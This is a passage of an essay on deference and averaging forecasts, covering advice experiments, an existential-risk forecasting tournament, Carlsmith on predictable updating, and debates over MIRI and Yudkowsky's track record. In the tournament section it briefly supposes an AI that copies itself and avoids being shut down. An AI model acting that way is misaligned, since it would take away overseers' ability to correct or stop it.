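Some people may refuse to average estimates because they misunderstand what averaging does. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) reports experiments in which many participants thought the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than a typical one of them. In fact, the average is more accurate whenever the truth lies between the two. If the true value is 100, guesses of 80 and 130 miss by 25 on average, but their midpoint misses by only 5. Soll and Larrick (2009) showed that people in advice experiments would have been more accurate if they had given the advice more weight.

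The loss grows when more advisers are available. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note that people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Their own experiments used questions such as how many calories an orange contains. Some participants had to suspend their own judgment, so like Lewis's Oliver they had no view of their own to favour. These participants made better use of the others' estimates and were more accurate.

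The data in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggest that few people can safely ignore a crowd. Of the 2,231 players in a forecasting game, 16% scored better than the average group of five, 5% scored better than the average group of ten, and only six, some of whom were probably lucky, beat the whole crowd.

Five experiments in *They don't Know Better than I do* come closest to the dispute between Lewis and Yudkowsky. Participants judged a display of moving dots and could base their final decision on either the display or the answers of a group of other people. Many preferred the display. They were more confident than those who chose the group's answers, but their confidence did not reflect greater accuracy, and ignoring the group made them less accurate.

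But participants in these experiments had no reason to fear that anyone was trying to mislead them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that people would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but argues that they bring habits from a world where trusting too much can harm them. A donor faces that risk when she listens to an organisation that wants her money.

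### When one person is much better than the other

Equal weighting works less well when abilities differ. Suppose your typical error is 1, your partner's is 3, and your errors are independent. Splitting the difference raises your typical error to about 1.6, so ignoring her estimate would be better. The best policy is to give her estimate 10% of the weight, but that reduces your error only to about 0.95.

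*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reviews experiments by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people privately judged the contrast of briefly shown images, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. Pairs with similar abilities did better together than their better member did alone, but very unequal pairs did not. According to *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, pairs benefited only if the weaker member had at least 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

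Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, asked how much weight members of such pairs gave each other's opinions. In Denmark, Iran and China, people gave nearly equal weight to both opinions, however much their abilities differed. They did this even when the researchers told them about the gap or paid them for the pair's accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision. Group members also tend to copy each other's confidence, which hides the differences between them.

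People adjusted too little for differences in ability both here and in the advice experiments, so the results are compatible even though people in the advice experiments trusted themselves too much. In Bailey's data, the best-sounding advisers got only 50% more weight than the worst-sounding. Lewis recommends equal weight only between peers, so he could accept all of these results. But his rule depends on people recognising who their peers are, and Mahmoodi's participants failed to act on differences in ability even with feedback, which people who work on existential risk rarely get.

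### Base rates for large projects

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who popularised the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in a 1993 paper, described a group in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision making. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, had given a similar estimate without using what he knew about comparable groups. When someone asked him about those groups, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The group carried on anyway and took eight years.

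Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, made this into a procedure. You rank finished projects of the same kind by how far each exceeded its budget, then add to your estimate according to how much risk of an overrun you can accept. For British rail projects, guidance he helped write in 2004 added 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. The larger addition raised an estimate of £255 million for a tram line in Edinburgh to about £400 million.

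The procedure makes sense where there are many past projects, but the evidence for it is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. A generous allowance may encourage contractors to spend it, which would make the forecast accurate without improving the planning. The size of past overruns is also disputable, because a project that grows between the first sketch and the final contract has a much larger overrun when measured from the sketch.

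Of the three habits, using base rates has the best support. It was a large part of the training that worked in all four years of the tournament, and it was associated with the most accurate forecasts in the fourth. It also corrects a common mistake in planning. Training in calibration has support from the same experiments, but nobody knows how much of the benefit came from it alone. Averaging the independent estimates of similar people also works well. The evidence for deference is weaker, because people are bad at acting on differences in reliability.

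### From three months to an unprecedented event

The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could see their scores. Mellers and colleagues compare the forecasters with other well-calibrated people, such as meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all get clear and repeated feedback. Schoemaker and Tetlock advise companies to work on predictions that fall between the obvious and the seemingly impossible. Many questions about existential risk may be outside that range.

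A base rate also needs past cases. One first-year question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One such result doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and they were right to lower their estimates as the deadline approached. But a danger with no deadline gives forecasters no such reason to lower their estimates, and an unprecedented one has no usual rate to start from.

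Brier scores are also of little use for judging small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 7% to each of many possible disasters, another gives 2%, and the true probability is 2%. The second forecaster's average score will be better by only 0.005. They would need about 125 independent questions, including two or three disasters, for this difference to be twice its typical random error. Forecasters can't collect such a record for human extinction, so they have to practise on smaller events and hope that the skill carries over.

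## Whose forecasts of existential risk have held up?

Anyone who wants to defer to others about existential risk has to choose whom to defer to. Specialists know the most about the dangers, while superforecasters have the best record of predicting other things. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put both groups into one competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The groups still disagreed after months of argument, so the tournament did not produce a shared estimate that a modest person would have had good reason to adopt.

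### The tournament

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on existential risk in general. Clancy (2023) describes the stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and finally showed everyone other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

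Since nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded the participants who came closest to predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This method encourages accurate forecasts only if the other participants' opinions are fairly accurate.

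In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute gave the overall results, and Rose Hadshar gave those for AI in a summary she wrote with the institute. These are the median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
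| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI figures in the first column come from about 30 AI experts, whose estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, although they could earn money by persuading others.

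Clancy's own work shows how much can depend on which group one believes. He asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that advances in biology may lead to deadlier pandemics. He uses the tournament's forecasts as his default and thinks anyone who rejects them has the burden of proof. But he calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. One version of his model implies that we should not speed science up if the experts are right and the future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who places an enormous value on the distant future should be reluctant. Clancy had to choose between the groups himself, and he leans toward the superforecasters.

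### Who were the experts?

The experts in the tournament may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suspected that people who volunteer to argue with strangers about existential risk for months are unusually open to strange ideas.

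Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote about taking part. He met only a small fraction of the participants, but he noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning, the main method of building modern AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so their skill in building AI systems may not make them better judges of existential risk. Those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may make people worry, in which case we should trust those who have studied them. Or people who already worry may be more likely to study the arguments, just as Lewis suspected that people who are already religious are more likely to become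 philosophers of religion. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey taken at one time.

### Why did neither side move?

Karger and colleagues think the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. That bias is harder to expose when nobody will learn the answer for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be. But this evidence is only about the worried participants, and the sceptics didn't change their minds either.

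Participants also gave more ordinary reasons. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent progress in AI was mostly hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed. Another participant said people had lost energy by the time the experts and superforecasters met, and a third doubted that written comments were a good way to discuss such a complicated subject.

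The Forecasting Research Institute tested some of these explanations in a smaller project in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk.

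Over the course of the study, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall may have had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

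Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

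The groups differed more about what would happen later. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing, the median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

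In these forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2008, and 15 years of further evidence about AI had not settled which starting point was better.

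### What does the stalemate say about modesty?

Aumann's theorem implies that at least one of its conditions failed in these debates, but not which side was at fault. The stalemate is evidence about how people behave when they disagree. It does not show that the participants would have been less accurate if they had moved toward each other, and doing so could still be a good rule even if hardly anyone follows it.

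The size of the gap creates a problem for anyone who wants to follow the rule, because "split the difference" doesn't specify how to average, and the method can matter a great deal when probabilities are very small. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25% accept each other as peers and agree to meet in the middle. The ordinary average of their credences is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.8%. Both methods treat the two people equally, but the first answer is about seven times the second. For Adam and Beatrice, who gave 0.8 and 0.4 to the tree being an oak, the two methods yield 0.60 and 0.62, so the choice hardly matters.

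The blogger Scott Alexander, an outsider, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* how the results changed his own forecast. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. When he disagrees with experts, his usual excuse is that they have bad incentives or don't understand statistics, but neither excuse worked well here. He also wishes that people who reject vaccines would trust experts over their own feelings, so it seemed hypocritical not to do the same. But he had read McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments and thought them weak. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, which was as far as he could sincerely go.

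Alexander joked that he was only following the participants' example, since the experts and superforecasters had refused to defer to each other. The joke points to a real difficulty, because someone who defers to the superforecasters' very low estimate for AI is apparently not following their example on how to handle disagreement, which was to keep one's own estimate.

### The score so far

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38. They included questions about AI, and language models did much better than most participants expected on three benchmarks, or standard tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to these results and to one from a mathematics competition:

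| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. It would be fairer to count that fact once, which favours the experts by somewhere between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would treat the four results as independent.

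The experts expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that specialists, or people who expect rapid change, are better forecasters in general.

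Forecasts of rapid progress in AI have often been wrong too. McCluskey understood why someone who followed AI through the news would remember 75 years of hype, with human-level AI always seeming about 30 years away. That record is a reasonable reference class, and many superforecasters seem to have relied on it in 2022, but it misled them because the field had changed.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants generally did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that extended the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to roughly the top sixth. This is good evidence for averaging, although even the median did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

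The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the experts are repeating the error of 2022. In spring 2026 the institute returned to a question from the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

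Participants in the same survey forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, under a demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would arrive before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast when an AI would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Superforecasters expected this in 2060 and experts in 2045. The two questions are different, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect advanced AI much later than experts do.

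Readers can easily misinterpret forecasting surveys. An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who answers 20% for "rapid" is predicting that 20% of panelists will choose that description, and may think the chance of rapid progress is much higher or lower. The institute corrected its report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error on this point.

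### From capabilities to extinction

Being right about AI's abilities is only weak evidence of being right about extinction, just as a person who correctly predicted how fast cars would become has not shown that they can predict road deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

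After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, this time defining it as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Among those who answered, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high. By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should therefore worry more if they see evidence that AGI is coming soon, but most of the disagreement would remain even if the two groups agreed about capabilities.

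Survival until 2100 wouldn't settle which forecast was better either. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and the experts put it at 3%, so survival would shift the odds between the two forecasts by only about 3%.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts, is a quicker but possibly unreliable test. Participants who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the five with the best scores had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. But five people is a very small sample, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scores may therefore partly measure how well they know each other.

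Estimates this small can also depend on the format of the question. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expects that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament did not test this.

### Should you wait for the consensus to move?

In an essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that if you already expect better-informed people to be more worried in five years, and you expect to agree with them then, you have a reason to be more worried now. A modest person who simply adopts the experts' current estimate, and changes it whenever they change theirs, would overlook this reason.

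The rule is about the average of your possible future credences, so you can still predict the direction of a change. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election expects tomorrow's newspaper to raise her credence to 100%. She can't raise it to 100% today, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will lower it to zero. Her average future credence is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 0.99, the same as her current credence.

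Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of only about 8% if the systems exist. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

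The rule also limits how likely you can think a large change of mind is. If your credence is 1%, you can give at most a 10% chance to its ever reaching 10%, because a higher chance would put your expected future credence above 1%. Carlsmith applies this to people who dismiss AI risk because no leading scientific journal has published a good argument for it. Suppose such a person has a credence below 0.1% but sees a 10% chance that a paper will appear within ten years and raise it above 1%. That possibility alone puts their expected future credence above 0.1%, so their current credence is too low.

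The same holds for deference to experts. Suppose their median is 3%, and you think it is equally likely to be 3% or 9% in five years. If you would adopt the later figure, your credence today should be 6%. If you stayed at 3%, you would be deferring to what they think now over what you expect them to think when they know more.

Some increases in worry are reasonable even when they are predictable. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is now 8%, and it will probably rise to 10% when you reach the first mile and see no sign. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe should expect to become somewhat more worried as it gets closer. But if their estimate of the risk jumps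 to 50%, they have either learned something surprising or were not taking their earlier beliefs seriously.

Future opinions can also be worse than present ones. A person who fears flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, and she should ignore this when she books the ticket. Experts might become more worried simply because their colleagues have. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but it does not rule out conformity.

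One reader objected to Carlsmith that a future self can't send information back, so everything depends on the reasons you have today for expecting the change. That is true, and it means that someone who defers to experts to avoid forming a view about AI must still form one to predict how the experts' views will change. The experts' record of underestimating AI's abilities is a good reason to expect them to raise their forecasts of those abilities, but a weaker reason to expect them to raise their forecasts of extinction. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on the public website Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. In the spring of 2023, the concerned specialists in the institute's project lowered theirs from 25% to 20%.

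## How should an outsider judge an argument they cannot check?

Most people who fund or join work on existential risk can't check the main argument for themselves. A donor can't work out in a weekend whether a mathematical theory of AI will matter in thirty years, but she can find out who is making the argument, how they respond to criticism and whether their earlier predictions came true. These facts are part of her evidence, even if the researchers would do better to think about the mathematics.

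### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky was in this position for years. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute. His view, published in a June 2010 blog post (GiveWell, 2010), was that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

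In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, making three objections to its theory and several more to the organisation. At first he had given his own opinion very little weight. The institute's arguments seemed to him to skip important steps, but he thought this could easily be because he didn't understand the subject well enough. He then talked at length with the institute's supporters, and with sceptics who he believed understood the issues. None of the supporters had a clear answer to his main objections, and he decided that these were not just a layman's misunderstandings.

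The institute hoped to develop a safe "utility function", a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, for an AI far more intelligent than any human. Karnofsky's first objection was that using one would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster at over 90%, even if 100 of the world's most able and experienced people had checked the institute's proof that the AI was safe. He quoted a comparison with cryptographers, who still discover mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. If the proof for an AI of this kind contained a mistake, people might not get a second attempt.

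Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would also drive the route itself. He thought programmers could build even a very powerful AI as a tool, which would be much safer because people could inspect each plan before acting on it. By encouraging work on agents, the institute might be making the danger worse.

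Third, he thought the institute had prepared for one very specific future. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

These three objections do not depend on what Karnofsky knew about the institute's people, but his other objections do. He thought that if the institute had argued such important claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak, Karnofsky suspected that they disagreed with the institute's main views. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had offered him another endorsement by quoting Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead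 developer of general AI, telling other developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky. Looks was a specialist, but his advice did not address whether to fund Yudkowsky.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute rarely tested itself. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people, but they had few of the successful companies, prizes or inventions he would have expected from such people. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but he pointed out that enjoyable essays about basketball wouldn't show that their author could play. He feared that people who thought themselves unusually rational would blame their critics' poor reasoning when they ought to be improving their own arguments. A theft of $118,803, equal to more than a fifth of the institute's 2009 budget, also bothered him.

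A donor shouldn't treat Karnofsky's objections to the theory and his objections to the organisation as independent reasons for doubt. His first complaint about the organisation was that it had never clearly answered his objections to the theory. If those objections were mistaken, its failure to answer them would be weaker evidence of incompetence. The theft, however, is a reason for doubt whatever one thinks about AI.

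### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, read a draft. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response strongly in the institute's favour.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser listed what the institute had added since September 2011: a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and closer supervision of staff. Three or four people now regularly checked the bank accounts, and the institute expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He said the changes meant only that the institute was finally reaching a basic level of organisation.

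Yudkowsky commented that these improvements would have been impossible if funding had stayed at the level of previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of them had cost very little and several came directly from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", and Karnofsky thought the institute overestimated its own general rationality. Yudkowsky explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the money had kept it going until it found someone who could.

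One reader had seen the same pattern at several other charities and thought it was normal for them to take years to learn the basics. Another wondered whether people who had ignored the standard books on management might also be ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That inference is natural for someone who can judge bookkeeping but not decision theory, but it is weak because many good mathematicians are bad at keeping accounts.

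The institute conceded less about tool AI. Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is getting the mathematics right, and that this isn't much easier for a system you call a tool. A reader who worked as a systems administrator said that once a program answered his questions reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Many companies have since done the same with language models, which began by answering questions and now carry out tasks. But companies train these models on huge amounts of data rather than writing their utility functions by hand, which supports Karnofsky's view that the institute had imagined the future too specifically. A donor in 2012 could not have known how either point would turn out.

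The institute also said that it wasn't committed to one design and that part of its job was to find out which approach was safest. Karnofsky answered that this raised the standard it had to meet. If an organisation promises to develop a particular theory, donors can compare it with others working on the same problem and see what it produces each year. Donors have less to check when an organisation promises to reduce the danger from AI by whatever means work best, so they must rely more on the quality of its staff.

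### The reversal and the grants

Karnofsky kept questioning the institute, which became MIRI in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asks who is doing what and hears that one of MIRI's workshops led to new work on the mathematics of probability.

In September 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and he considered AI risk an outstanding cause for donors. He explained that he had once guessed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying but hadn't bothered to give them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. He changed his mind as he got to know the researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He had wrongly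 taken the experts' silence as a sign that they had considered the danger and dismissed it.

He had become much more worried about AI, but when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it said publicly that it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It had asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers, and concluded that progress had been limited and that the work was unlikely to reduce the risk by much. It made the grant partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem early and was trying an unusual approach.

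In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. That work is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was also funding other groups in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. Two-year grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020 brought the total to more than $14 million.

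It is hard to tell how much Karnofsky's scrutiny helped the institute. The changes on Muehlhauser's list began eight months before the critique appeared. Karnofsky had raised some of the same complaints with the institute in early 2011, and this may have contributed to the changes, but the new management is a simpler explanation. The critique did lead Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to publish long replies, which included the discussion of tool AI that Karnofsky had been unable to find.

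The reviews of MIRI's papers had a clearer effect. One set of reviews kept the first grant small, and a later review was the main reason for a much larger one. This was object-level scrutiny, although Karnofsky had to hire others to do it. His request for endorsements was less useful. The basic argument was already several years old when many prominent people began to speak about AI risk in 2014 and 2015, so their earlier silence was weak evidence of its quality. A donor who waited for such endorsements would have missed the field's early years, but she would also have avoided an organisation that was losing a large part of its budget to theft. The grants don't show whether MIRI's research was valuable, since MIRI said in 2020 that the main programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

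### Yudkowsky's past predictions

A donor who can't assess someone's current theory can look at how their earlier ones turned out. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that humanity could only hope to "die with dignity". The essay contained few new arguments, but it frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, thought that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate because of who he was. Garfinkel had already discussed gaps in the arguments themselves with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He examined Yudkowsky's track record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

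Two of his examples are clear failures. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It was also designing a new programming language to help build that AI.

Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing a program that would improve itself and soon transform the world. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had thought more important than Yudkowsky did. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive when they still had large gaps, and had relied too much on a theorem about rational choice. He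 found no place where Yudkowsky had publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and showed some tendency to hold dramatic views too confidently. He advised people to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but to defer to him no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel estimated the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high.

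Critics replied that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before roughly 2002, and that the 2001 forecast was presented as "only a guess". They added that he still believed several of the disputed claims, so it made no sense to blame him for not retracting them. They also objected to the choice of examples, which Garfinkel had openly called cherry-picked, because a list of failures can't show how often someone fails. Listing only the six misses could make someone who got 94 of 100 bold predictions right look hopeless.

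Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought the post neglected Yudkowsky's main success, which was to identify an important problem and develop many of the early arguments about it. People who never make big claims have no big mistakes to list, and Ngo wrote that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who does original work. Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original even if you shouldn't adopt their probabilities.

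Another commenter pointed out why a funder would care about the exact probability. If you are 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, work on deadly pandemics loses nearly all its value, because it matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't. If you are 50% sure, that work keeps half its value. Ngo thought funders rarely face such simple choices and gain more from learning which considerations matter. That is probably true of a researcher choosing a project, but someone dividing a budget between AI and pandemics needs a probability.

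Garfinkel later said he should have either defended his advice about deference properly or dropped it and presented the examples as evidence. He would also have explained how he chose the examples. He had picked the beliefs that seemed to have guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realised he couldn't show they were representative. He might have left out the example about rational choice. But he still thought the nanotechnology forecast mattered, because Yudkowsky had built an organisation and years of work around it, which few people do with the opinions they hold at 20.

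That seems a fair defence of including it. The examples are good evidence that Yudkowsky can be very confident and wrong about a technology he has studied closely. But we can't use them to compare his record with anyone else's, because nobody has examined his rivals' records in the same way.

### The Olympiad forecasts

A better comparison requires two people to forecast the same event before it happens. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky does, had trouble finding such an event because their theories were mostly about different things. In November 2021 they settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%.

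In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI had reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of that year's six problems. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, so someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now give Yudkowsky about a 67% chance. His forecast was also well above those of both groups in the 2022 tournament, but he too had thought failure was more likely.

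A single result can't do much more than this, and this one tested only how fast AI would get better at mathematics, not whether AI would improve in sudden jumps or be hard to control.

### Ngo's request for predictions

Ngo had asked for evidence of this kind in 2021, in a written conversation with Yudkowsky about how AI would develop. They discussed expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing each possible outcome by how likely and how desirable it is. Yudkowsky thought the theory described something fundamental about all capable minds, and used it to argue that a powerful AI would pursue its goals in dangerous ways. Ngo asked how much successful predictions, for example in economics, supported the theory.

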